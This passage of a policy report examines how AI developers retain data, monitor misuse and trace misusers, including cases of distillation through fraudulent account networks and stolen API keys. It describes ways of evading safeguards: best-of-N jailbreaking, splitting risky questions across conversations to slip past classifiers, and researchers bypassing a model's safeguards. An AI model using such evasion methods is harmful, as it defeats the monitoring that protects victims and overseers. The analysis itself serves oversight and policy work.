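| Gemini on Google Cloud | No abuse log | Prompts only, up to 90 days | No separate period |

Suppose the scammer used the tutoring firm's account on March 1 and the victim went to the police on April 15. OpenAI would normally have deleted the text by March 31. Google would still have it if the scammer had used the Gemini API, but only until April 25. Anthropic could have it until 2028 if its classifiers (software that sorts text by type of harm) had flagged the request. But a well-written scam message can look just like a real bank notice, so the classifiers might not have flagged it.

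Anthropic may keep a classifier's score for five years longer than the text it scored. During that time, Anthropic could know that the classifier had flagged one of the firm's requests but be unable to check whether it was right.

Thirty days is also only an upper limit. Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the company doesn't retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. An investigator therefore may not find the content of an ordinary request to an older Claude model, even the next day.

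Google Cloud logs suspicious prompts only for customers on its standard online terms. Customers with a negotiated Master Agreement are exempt by default, so the tutoring firm would probably face more logging than a multinational bank.

Some features also store content for the customer's own use. OpenAI keeps uploaded files and saved conversations until the customer deletes them, and Anthropic keeps batches of requests for 29 days. Evidence of a scam might therefore remain in a saved conversation for years unless the scammer deletes it.

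### What zero data retention leaves behind

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the model developer doesn't store a customer's prompts or its answers after responding. OpenAI has to approve customers for ZDR, and Anthropic enables it separately for each organization through its sales team. A scammer with a new account and $5 of credit is therefore unlikely to have it.

The developer still has the account and billing records. According to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, for example, Google still records token counts and response times when a customer uses OpenAI's models on Google Cloud with zero data retention. An investigator could learn that the account was active, but not what anyone asked.

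Zero data retention also has exceptions for content. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report such material. Anthropic's exception is much broader. It may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, so zero retention applies only to traffic that its classifiers do not flag.

Developers can check a request for misuse without storing it, because classifiers can run while the model is processing it. For its cyber models, OpenAI adds a check that can block a request from a zero data retention (ZDR) customer, sometimes partway through a streamed answer. Its temporary suspensions for suspicious cyber activity also apply to ZDR customers, so OpenAI must presumably keep some count of earlier flags, even if it has discarded the text.

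These checks work best when a single request reveals the danger. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or detection tools in another. Each question might come from an honest security engineer, so a classifier that evaluates them separately is unlikely to flag either.

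OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention (ZDR) for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse by a customer. It may then keep flagged content and have staff review it. It promises to notify the customer in writing first, which is fair to honest customers but also gives those misusing the models time to leave.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and began requiring 30 days of retention for both. It calls models under this rule Covered Models, which now include the 5.1 and 5.2 versions of both. The rule overrode earlier zero-retention agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

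A customer with zero data retention (ZDR) could keep it for older models. Fable 5 was available only in workspaces where an administrator had turned on retention, and requests for it from any other workspace returned an error. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* says the change isn't retroactive, so turning on retention gave investigators no access to earlier requests.

Anthropic's reason for retaining data was that some misuse is visible only across many requests. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. If each version had a hypothetical 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 300 would succeed is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Without records of earlier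 attempts, a monitoring system can't link them. Anthropic also mentioned espionage, extortion campaigns and stolen customer credentials, which are easier to spot with a record of the customer's normal behavior.

By default, none of Anthropic's staff could read the stored text. If a classifier flagged something, a small group of approved reviewers could read it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless a classifier had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it.

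Anthropic predicted in a risk report, quoted by Channel Insider, that retention would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". According to Anthropic, customers generally saw the security value, but many in regulated industries found the rule hard to accept. They may have to notify all their own customers and rewrite contracts when they add a company that stores sensitive data. Some also handle material that only certain people may see, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, so they wanted their own staff to review any flags.

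Competitors made the retention rule harder to defend. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* called the rule a "big unforced error", especially since OpenAI and others had kept zero data retention. On August 19, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system for finding patterns across requests without giving OpenAI staff access to the text.

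### Moving the logs to the customer

Anthropic's alternative was Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), the scheme mentioned earlier that sends alerts to large customers. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers and announced it on September 1, 2026. The customer stores the prompts and answers in its own cloud account, where Anthropic's software checks a rolling window of traffic for misuse such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons.

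Customers choose whether to use their own storage, their own encryption keys, and fully automated review without Anthropic staff. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud providers for the storage.

Each alert is a "Safety Case" that the customer's security team can load into its usual monitoring software. It contains no prompts or responses, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), so the team has to look up the conversations in its own storage to find out what happened.

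EFS wasn't ready when Anthropic announced it, so in the meantime the company let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ZDR. For those customers, it temporarily gave up the records that it had described in June as necessary.

EFS entered public beta in late November, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, November 24, 2026). Only eligible organizations can use it, and Microsoft Foundry doesn't support it yet. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud provider runs the monitoring and the data stays in that provider's environment.

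OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, is now one of its listed data controls. It also works with storage that the customer controls, but OpenAI receives part of each alert:

| | Who stores the text | Who gets the alert | Can the developer's staff read flagged text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30-day retention | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Approved reviewers can |
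| Anthropic, EFS with every option on | The customer | The customer | No |
| OpenAI, ZDR with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The customer gets the full alert, OpenAI its category and severity | Only if the customer shares it |

### Who is accountable when the customer gets the alert?

Suppose an employee of a large bank uses Claude to break into a supplier's network over several weeks. Under the 30-day rule, an Anthropic reviewer could read the flagged requests, suspend the account and warn the supplier. With every EFS option on, the alert goes to the bank's security team, which can use the bank's login records to find the employee.

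But the bank may dismiss the employee and say nothing, because telling the supplier could lead to a lawsuit. This can happen even if nobody at the bank is involved in the attack. The supplier may never learn that an alert existed, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention Anthropic receiving a copy.

In OpenAI's system, someone outside the bank would at least know that a serious cyber alert had occurred. OpenAI could limit the account and ask for an explanation. Its staff couldn't check that explanation against the text unless the bank shared the text, so OpenAI would have to rely partly on the bank's word.

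EFS is still better for investigators than ordinary ZDR, under which there may be no copy of the text. With EFS, the bank has a copy that a court can order it to produce. The Stack reported that customers store the data under their own retention policies. A bank with strict record-keeping rules might keep it for much longer than 30 days, but a customer that wanted to hide something would have an incentive to delete it quickly.

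The risk also depends on who gets access. The customers that helped design EFS include some of the largest American banks, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* states that applying doesn't guarantee approval. A shell company set up for scams would have trouble qualifying. The arrangement mainly weakens outside oversight of established companies, where misuse would likely come from an employee, an intruder or an AI agent that exceeds its instructions.

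### Police and courts

In the United States, police requests for customer records usually fall under the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law on data that communications and computing services hold for their customers. With a subpoena, police can get a customer's name, address, payment details, connection times and IP addresses. They generally need a warrant to get the content of communications, and a judge must find probable cause to issue one. Courts haven't fully settled how the law applies to AI prompts.

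Police can also require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable once, while they get the warrant. The request must arrive before the records are deleted. In the earlier example, a request on March 25 could save the scammer's prompts at OpenAI, but one on April 15 would probably be too late. Police in another country often have to go through a treaty process that takes months, so an early request matters even more for them.

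When Google announced in late 2024 that it would keep logs of paid Gemini API use for 55 days, it listed "required legal or regulatory disclosures" as one purpose. Willison remarked that this sounded as if someone could subpoena Google for a customer's logged API calls.

Police can't use a warrant to recover text that nobody stored. If the customer has the only copy, police have to get it from the customer, which may be the suspect. They also have to know which customer to ask, because they can't ask every EFS customer to search its own logs when they have only a scam message and no suspect.

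It can also be unclear which company holds the records when customers use a model through a cloud platform. According to Anthropic, retained data from Covered Models stays in Google's environment when customers use them on Google Cloud. But Google's rules call for customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on its platform to enable sharing with Anthropic, so police might need to ask both companies for records.

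OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of the government requests they receive. A request for an account holder's name depends on very different records from a request for stored prompts, so a single total is a poor measure of traceability.

### Other companies and victims

If OpenAI bans a scammer, it may want to warn Anthropic. An email address or IP address can be enough for Anthropic to find the same person among its customers. The Stored Communications Act generally lets a provider give account records to another company, but it restricts sharing content except for purposes such as protecting the provider's own service. Privacy law and the provider's promises may limit sharing further. With EFS, Anthropic would have less to share in return, because the customer has both the alert and the text.

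A victim who doesn't know the scammer's name can often sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court for permission to subpoena the model developer for the account holder's details. The victim must first know which developer to subpoena, and the developer may provide only the name someone typed at signup. Courts have generally read the Act as barring providers from disclosing the content of communications in response to a civil subpoena, but the victim can ask the account holder for copies once they know who that is. If the account belongs to the tutoring firm, the firm's own logs may be the best evidence, provided it has kept them.

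Lawsuits can also change how long a developer keeps data. In May 2025, a federal judge hearing The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered ordinary API traffic, so a scammer's messages could be kept past the usual 30 days, but it did not cover ZDR traffic. OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended that September.

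## How were known misusers identified?

The scammers and thieves in the earlier examples were invented. In several real cases from 2025 and 2026, investigators traced misuse of a model to a company or a person using payment details, network records, court proceedings and the misusers' own mistakes. None of the investigators publicly credited an ID check.

### 24,000 accounts and three companies

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of training their own models on Claude's answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Claude answered more than 16 million of their requests, sent through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used proxy services, which run large networks of accounts and resell access. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at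 once and mixed the requests used for copying with those of unrelated customers. The networks replaced accounts that Anthropic banned.

| Company | Exchanges | Evidence Anthropic describes | How far it traced the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronized traffic, shared payment methods, request metadata | Specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched public profiles | The company, with links to senior staff |
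| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that fit its product plans | The company |

In the DeepSeek case, identical traffic patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods showed that many accounts belonged together. Anthropic could then treat them as many identities belonging to one entity, in Maleki and colleagues' terms, but it still didn't know who controlled the accounts. Request metadata led it to individual researchers. Anthropic doesn't describe this metadata. The time of a request or its token count could hardly match anyone's public profile, so the metadata in the Moonshot case, at least, must have included something more personal.

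Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still copying Claude. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. IP addresses also helped Anthropic identify the actors, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

This evidence includes no verified names. Anthropic introduced its ID check in April 2026, so the case can't show whether that check would have worked. The most useful information the account owners provided was probably their payment details, which helped Anthropic connect accounts even if the billing names were false.

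Some of the accounts had apparently come through educational accounts, security research programs and startup accounts. Anthropic responded by tightening verification for all three routes, which it said people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Fraudulent users presumably chose them because a student or startup gets better terms than an ordinary new customer.

### What 670 exchanges per account says about limits

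Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account. If an exchange used 5,000 tokens at $5 per million (both invented figures), an average account would have spent about $17 over the whole campaign. Anthropic's lowest standard tier now allows $500 a month, so a spending limit at that level would not have affected the average account.

Capping every account at 67 exchanges, a tenth of the average, would have forced the companies to use more accounts, about 240,000 in total. The deterrent effect would depend on the price of an account, and phone verifications can cost well under a dollar. The cap would also have made the API useless to the tutoring firm, whose 5,000 pupils could use up 67 exchanges in a morning.

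The number of exchanges per account varied widely. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, which works out at between 3,800 and 17,000 per account. The remaining accounts averaged about 560. Accounts in a resale network may also have carried other customers' traffic, so their total use could have been higher than these figures.

Anthropic attributed a later and far more intense campaign to Alibaba, with 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 and a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. At the peak, each account averaged about 850 exchanges a day, more than the average account in the February case made in total. That is still only about one request every 100 seconds, and the tutoring firm would match it if one in six pupils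 asked one question a day.

An account like this doesn't look suspicious by itself. Anthropic found the earlier campaigns by searching across accounts for near-identical prompts that arrived tens of thousands of times and targeted the same narrow ability. This is why the 30-day rule discussed earlier matters more for copying than for a single dangerous request.

Smaller extraction attempts may not need a network of accounts. Google reported an attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning abilities with more than 100,000 prompts, according to The Hacker News. One account sending one request per second could send 100,000 prompts in about 28 hours.

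### How sure is the attribution?

Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that it had named the right companies. Outsiders can't check the identifications because the announcement describes the metadata but doesn't include it. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it used the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

The evidence about who used the accounts seems stronger than the evidence about why, at least for DeepSeek, whose 150,000 exchanges were less than 1% of the total. A DeepSeek researcher who bought Claude access from a reseller for everyday programming could leave the same personal metadata as one collecting training data. Anthropic says the prompts differed from normal use. Some were requests for Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which is useful for training another model. The MiniMax traffic is harder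 to explain innocently, because it matched the company's product plans and changed direction within a day.

Fortune (2026) asked where industry standard practice begins. Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones. But this dispute is about what the companies were entitled to do, and doesn't cast doubt on who did it.

China's Ministry of Commerce went further, denying that Chinese companies had distilled American models and arguing that distillation was common in both countries. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes this as the first direct Chinese government response to accusations about Kimi K3, a model Moonshot released in July 2026. The ministry was therefore answering a later accusation, and its general denial doesn't explain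 the shared payment methods or the metadata from February.

On September 8, the National Security Agency and other US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting abilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. This lends some support to Anthropic's claims, though the agencies may have relied partly on what American developers told them.

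By September, Anthropic's own list had grown to seven laboratories, which used proxy networks, fake accounts and exchanges harvested from users, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic also claimed that some laboratories had secretly forwarded their customers' prompts to Claude and presented the answers as their models' own. Some of those prompts contained sensitive military and government data, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026).

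If that is right, some people who wrote requests to Claude didn't know they were using it. An investigator who identified one of them from the contents of a prompt would have found a customer of the laboratory, not the person who set up the fraudulent account.

### A résumé among the attacker's files

In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into the systems of South Korean banks and other financial companies. Moon (2026), in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, reported that regulators had confirmed incidents at 16 companies and that roughly 100,000 people's personal information had been exposed. Several of the targets were supporting systems for employees or loan brokers, not the main banking platforms.

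The security company CrowdStrike traced the attacker's servers, recovered records of sessions with AI tools, and published its findings on October 7. The attacker had used Anthropic's Claude Code together with ARTEX, a free Chinese-developed program that connects to outside language models and automates the search for security flaws. The attack also involved DeepSeek, GLM and Grok models, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026).

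In one session, the user asked Claude to write a résumé for a security researcher and gave a Telegram account, an age, an educational background and a location in Maoming, a city in Guangdong province. CrowdStrike said these details likely belonged to the attacker, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026). The details suggested a 26-year-old. In another session, the user asked where people sell stolen Korean data.

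The résumé is much weaker evidence of identity than a name and a passport. People write résumés for friends, and a criminal looking for work might invent a person or use someone else's details. In NIST's terms, everything in the résumé is a claimed identity. A man who answered a call to a phone number in CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter.

CrowdStrike had "moderate confidence" that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money, based on the choice of ARTEX and prompts in Chinese. It couldn't confirm a link between the attacker and the man in the résumé, according to *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026). CrowdStrike titled its own report *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026).

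The investigation therefore identified a possible suspect, but no public evidence shows which Anthropic account he used. Usually, the developer knows the account first and has to look for the person. Neither Anthropic nor the South Korean police responded to Reuters, so an ID check or signup record may have helped without being reported.

Anthropic's records would be a good test of CrowdStrike's theory. The theory would be much more convincing if the sessions led to an account whose phone number, card or login location matched the résumé. If they led to a reseller, or to a company whose key someone had stolen, the résumé would remain the best lead. Police would have to act quickly, because by late October Anthropic could normally have deleted API requests from late September.

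Records from one model developer would still cover only part of the attack, because the attacker used several companies' models. Some of those models have downloadable weights, so they can run on rented or private hardware without a customer account that any model developer could look up.

### When the verified customer is the victim

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to make forbidden images through the Azure OpenAI Service, which sells OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. It investigated and concluded that thieves had stolen the keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

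According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), Azure users had to provide an accurate name, location and contact details, and Microsoft restricted the OpenAI service to customers who met its eligibility criteria. These records correctly led Microsoft to the companies that owned the stolen keys, but those companies were victims. A stricter check would have given Microsoft a more reliable way to contact them, without providing any more information about the thieves.

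The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, had three kinds of members. Creators wrote the software, providers adapted it and sold access, and users made the images, many of them sexual images of celebrities. Requests passed through the group's server before reaching Microsoft, so Microsoft's connection records led to that server and not directly to the users.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified defendants in federal court in Virginia in December 2024. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. After the case became public in January, group members speculated online about who the defendants were, and some emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025). On February 27, 2025, seven months after discovering the misuse, Microsoft named four people.

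The amended complaint describes 13 people in all, and shows how uneven the results were:

| What Microsoft disclosed | Number of people | Role |
|---|---|---|
| A full name | 4 | Creating or supplying the tools |
| A US state, with the name withheld | 1 | Creating or supplying the tools |
| An alias and an apparent country | 1 | Creating or supplying the tools |
| An alias only | 4 | Using the tools |
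| An apparent country only | 3 | Using the tools |

Microsoft publicly named four of the six people who allegedly built or ran the service and none of the seven who allegedly used it. One likely reason is that running a service leaves more traces than using one. The complaint connects the named defendants to code repositories, web domains and servers, whereas a user might appear only as a nickname in a log. Microsoft held back at least one name because of possible criminal proceedings, so it knows more names than the table shows.

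The evidence from the group's own members calls for caution, since someone facing a lawsuit has a reason to blame someone else. These are also allegations in a civil complaint. Microsoft says it learned the names through "investigation and discovery"; discovery is the legal process for obtaining evidence from other parties. The lawsuit and the traces the defendants left therefore helped Microsoft identify people beyond those named in its customer database.

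The images also carried a digital label from Azure that identified its OpenAI service as the source. The label could help an investigator who found an image online decide which company to contact, but it didn't identify the customer, and the group's software could remove it.

### How common are leaked keys?

Microsoft's announcement says that the group collected exposed credentials from public sources, although the complaint adds that Microsoft doesn't know exactly how the group got all of them. Public sources would have offered many. GitGuardian (2026), a company that searches published code for passwords and keys, found 1,275,105 credentials for AI services in code that developers published on GitHub in 2025. That was 81% more than in 2024, while leaked credentials of all kinds rose by 34%.

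Most of these secrets would not let a thief use a frontier model. The total includes secrets for databases, search services and other tools that developers build around models. According to SC Media, secrets for these supporting services were five times as likely to leak as those for core services like OpenAI or Anthropic. If that means five supporting-service secrets leaked for every core one, about 210,000 of the secrets were for core services. Some of those keys had probably stopped working before anyone else found them, but the count also leaves out keys that thieves took from private systems.

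Leaked OpenRouter keys may be the next problem. Leaks of these keys rose by 4,661%, compared with 220% for Claude keys. If a thief uses the tutoring firm's OpenRouter key, OpenAI has to go through both OpenRouter and the tutoring firm before anyone starts looking for the thief.

GitGuardian also found that long-lived secrets made up 60% of the violations of its customers' security policies. This supports the seven-day limit on keys in Anthropic's cyber program.

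### Two groups in Anthropic's threat report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) presents case studies of misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One case was a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operators used Claude to automate much of the work, from sending deceptive emails to rebuilding malware that security software had detected.

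Anthropic links this operation to Midnight Blizzard, a group that other investigators had already connected to the Russian state. It based this attribution on the group's methods and choice of targets, which are consistent with Russian state espionage. It also identified one operator as a Russian speaker with the handle "JackPoterz", but the operator's real name is not public. A probable organization and a handle may be enough for a government deciding how to respond, but a prosecutor would need more.

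The second case involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. One French-speaking operator used three aliases and made several mistakes, including exposing a server's address and the credentials for some of the group's tools. Investigators can often connect clues like these to other crimes, even when the account that sent the requests belongs to someone else.

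In this case, some of the requests did come from someone else's account. The attackers stole AI API keys belonging to one of their targets and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. As in the Microsoft case, looking up the key's owner would have led to a victim. If the key had expired after seven days, the attackers would have had access for at most a week, unless they could steal its replacement.

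Neither case study reports that a verified identity helped identify the misusers. The DeepSeek campaign is still the clearest example of account records helping, because shared payment methods linked the accounts. Account records may also have helped in another case from the report, in which a group that CyberScoop describes as Chinese undergraduates worked on developing software exploits. Anthropic could have learned that they were students from signup details or, as with the résumé, from their requests to Claude.

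Anthropic also warns that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable clue to who is behind it, because AI lets individuals run operations that once needed a skilled team. Adam Meyers, who oversees the CrowdStrike team that investigated the South Korean case, told Moon that AI had done "all of it" for a relatively unskilled attacker. If investigators can infer less from the attack itself, they have to depend more on records of accounts, payments and connections.

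### The people who don't appear in these cases

These cases are too poor a sample to show that ID checks don't help, because each involves someone whom a company detected, investigated and chose to write about. Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable and novel ones and "aren't typical misuse". If a scammer verified an account with a real passport and Anthropic passed the name to the police, the case might be too routine to publish.

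Reports are also more likely to include personal details about careless misusers. The South Korean suspect, for example, is known because of a résumé. An attacker who used a separate account for personal tasks might appear in a similar report as an unidentified person, or might never be connected to the attack.

The most important group missing from the known cases is the people who gave up. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model and the developer catches 5% of those who try. Without an ID check, the developer catches 50 people. If a check persuades 600 of the 1,000 to leave, the developer catches 20 of the remaining 400. All 20 passed the check, so anyone who reads only about them will think the check stopped nobody, although it stopped 60% of the people who wanted to misuse the model.

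Counting cases before and after the change doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If the developer also improved its monitoring and caught 12.5% of the remaining 400, it would again catch 50 people, even though misuse had fallen by more than half.

Anthropic's report contains an example of this difficulty. Only one of its misuse cases, a distillation case, involved Claude Fable or Mythos-class models, and several explanations fit this. Anthropic points to the safeguards that limit what these models will do for an attacker. The 30-day retention rule and the vetting of Mythos users may also have deterred people. But Fable 5 came out on June 9, so it was available for less than three months of the nine-month period, and some misuse may have gone undetected.

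### How to measure deterrence

A model developer could learn more from an experiment. It could require a random half of its new customers to pass an ID check before their first request, then count confirmed misuse in each half over the next six months. Customers who left when asked for ID would still have to count as part of their original group, because their departure is part of the effect. Staff who review suspicious activity shouldn't know which customers had verified, or they might look less closely at those who had.

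The developer would also need to estimate how much misuse it missed. One method comes from ecology, where researchers catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose automated classifiers find 60 abusive accounts, a separate investigation of payment records finds 40, and 12 accounts appear on both lists. The payment investigation found 12 of the classifiers' 60, or a fifth. If its 40 accounts are also a fifth of all abusive accounts, there are about 200 in total. The two methods together found 88 and missed about 112. The estimate is too low if both methods tend to catch the same careless people, which seems likely.

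To find out whether the checks help identify misusers, the developer could record four facts about every serious investigation: whether it identified an account, a company or a person; which evidence led there; how long that took; and whether the identification was correct. The last fact is the hardest to get because it may depend on a confession or a court case. Without it, a check that often leads to the innocent owner of a stolen API key would look as successful as one that leads to the thief.

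It is useful to know how many banned customers return and how soon, but the developer can count only those it recognizes. To test how often it misses one, it would also need staff to pose as banned customers trying to return.

Even a good experiment at one company can't show whether a deterred customer gave up or switched to another company. The attacker in South Korea already used several companies' models and could have kept using the others if one had closed the account. To find out, developers would have to compare records of people who abandoned an ID check, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

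## Can a model developer establish nationality, location or ownership?

The investigators in these cases were looking for a name, but export controls and some of the developers' own sales rules depend on a customer's location, citizenship or company ownership. A developer can be sure of one of these and know nothing about the other two. Because of this, all of Anthropic's customers, including Americans, lost access to its newest models in June 2026.

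### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to ordinary customers, while Mythos 5 went only to a small group of security partners. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter required a license to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", with criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. That night Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

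According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic considered the order disproportionate because less capable models could find the same flaws.

On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to named organizations, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The exemption covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed restricted until June 30, when the government lifted the restrictions on both models. Access began to return on July 1.

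Neither step required Anthropic to find out anyone's nationality. The first required matching accounts to organizations on a list, which a business check can do. Before the second, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It got its models back by changing what they would answer, without learning more about who was using them.

### Why Americans lost access too

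Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, that the "net effect" was that it had to disable the models for all customers to ensure compliance. It didn't explain why it couldn't block only foreigners.

Journalists gave a reason for the shutdown. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* said the company had no way to apply the rule at the time. S&P Global (2026) later attributed the shutdown to the difficulty of telling US and foreign users apart at scale. Kahn's (2026) *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* stayed closer to the statement, reporting only that Anthropic felt it had no choice, given the order's scope.

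Anthropic gave much the same reason on June 30, writing that the order took effect immediately and "we had no reliable way to verify nationality ...". That claim covers only real-time checks, and a company that can't check nationality in an evening might manage it in three months. Anthropic also disputed the order and had an interest in showing that it was unworkable. But the claim is consistent with the company's signup process, which doesn't collect proof of nationality.

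Anthropic was better placed to establish the nationality of its staff than of its customers. According to its privacy notice for job applicants, it collects their nationality, citizenship and right-to-work information.

### Deemed exports

Under US law, a company can export technology without sending it abroad. A regulation quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* defines releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. If an engineer in Boston shows a controlled design to a French colleague on a temporary work visa, that counts as an export to France.

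Unlike "foreign national", the phrase Anthropic used, the legal term "foreign person" excludes lawful permanent residents of the United States and includes companies incorporated abroad. If two of the tutoring firm's founders had Indian passports but only one had a green card, the order would bar only the founder without one. It would also bar a company incorporated in Germany even if all its staff were American.

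Lutnick's letter combined this idea with an ordinary export control. Read literally, "any destination worldwide" includes an American using Fable 5 from a hotel in Paris. To sort its users, Anthropic would have needed to know who and where they were.

Lawyers doubted that the order was legal. Harvard Law Review considers it a stretch to call use of Fable 5 a "release" of the technology, because users see the model's answers but never its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software isn't an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the Commerce Department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power.

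The government's best argument is probably that distillation lets customers extract some of the technology from the model's answers alone. According to Harvard Law Review, however, the deemed export rules exempt object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can reconstruct source code from it with a lot of work.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, and the government lifted the controls a week later. The legal question matters for identity checks because, without the deemed-export rule, a developer would have little reason to ask about the citizenship of someone in Ohio.

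### What sorting users would have required

The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that, for customers, complying with the order would involve more than controlling who logs in to Claude. Compliance could extend to internal tools, autonomous agents and any other system that sends prompts to a controlled model through the API. A company might be responsible if a foreign employee, contractor or affiliate could use the model, even indirectly.

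For the tutoring firm, that would mean collecting facts about several groups:

| Who or what reaches the model | What someone would have to establish | Who might know |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | Where it is incorporated | The company register |
| The four founders | Citizenship or US permanent residence, and location | The founders |
| Employees using an internal tool | The same | The firm, for staff it hired in the US |
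| Freelance contractors | The same | Perhaps only the contractors |
| 5,000 pupils | The same | The pupils' families |
| An automated agent | The same, for everyone who directs it or sees its answers | The firm, if it keeps good logs |

The firm probably knows the citizenship or immigration status of its US staff, because US employers must check that new employees are allowed to work in the country. It has no similar reason to ask children who need help with math about theirs.

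Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* already forbid customers to give access to anyone whom US law bars from receiving it. Anthropic could have tried to rely on this clause, but that would only move the duty of checking nationality to the tutoring firm, which doesn't have the information either. The firm could ask its 5,000 pupils to state their nationality, but their answers would be unverified.

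Blocking whole accounts wouldn't have preserved much access. If only one pupil in 1,000 were a foreign person, the chance that an app with 5,000 pupils had none would be 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Anthropic would have had to block almost every app of that size, and the real share of foreign users is surely higher. A ten-person company that used the model only for its own work would have been more likely to qualify, but Anthropic would still have had to take the company's word for who its ten people were.

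### Which evidence shows which fact

| | Location | Nationality | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful evidence | IP address, device time zone, billing country | Passport, some national ID cards | Shareholder records for each company in the chain |
| What it can miss | A VPN or a server in another country | A second citizenship, US permanent residence | Control through contracts, or owners who hide behind others |
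| How often it changes | Whenever the person travels | Rarely | Whenever someone sells shares |
| Whom it covers | Whoever or whatever connects | The person who shows the document | The company |

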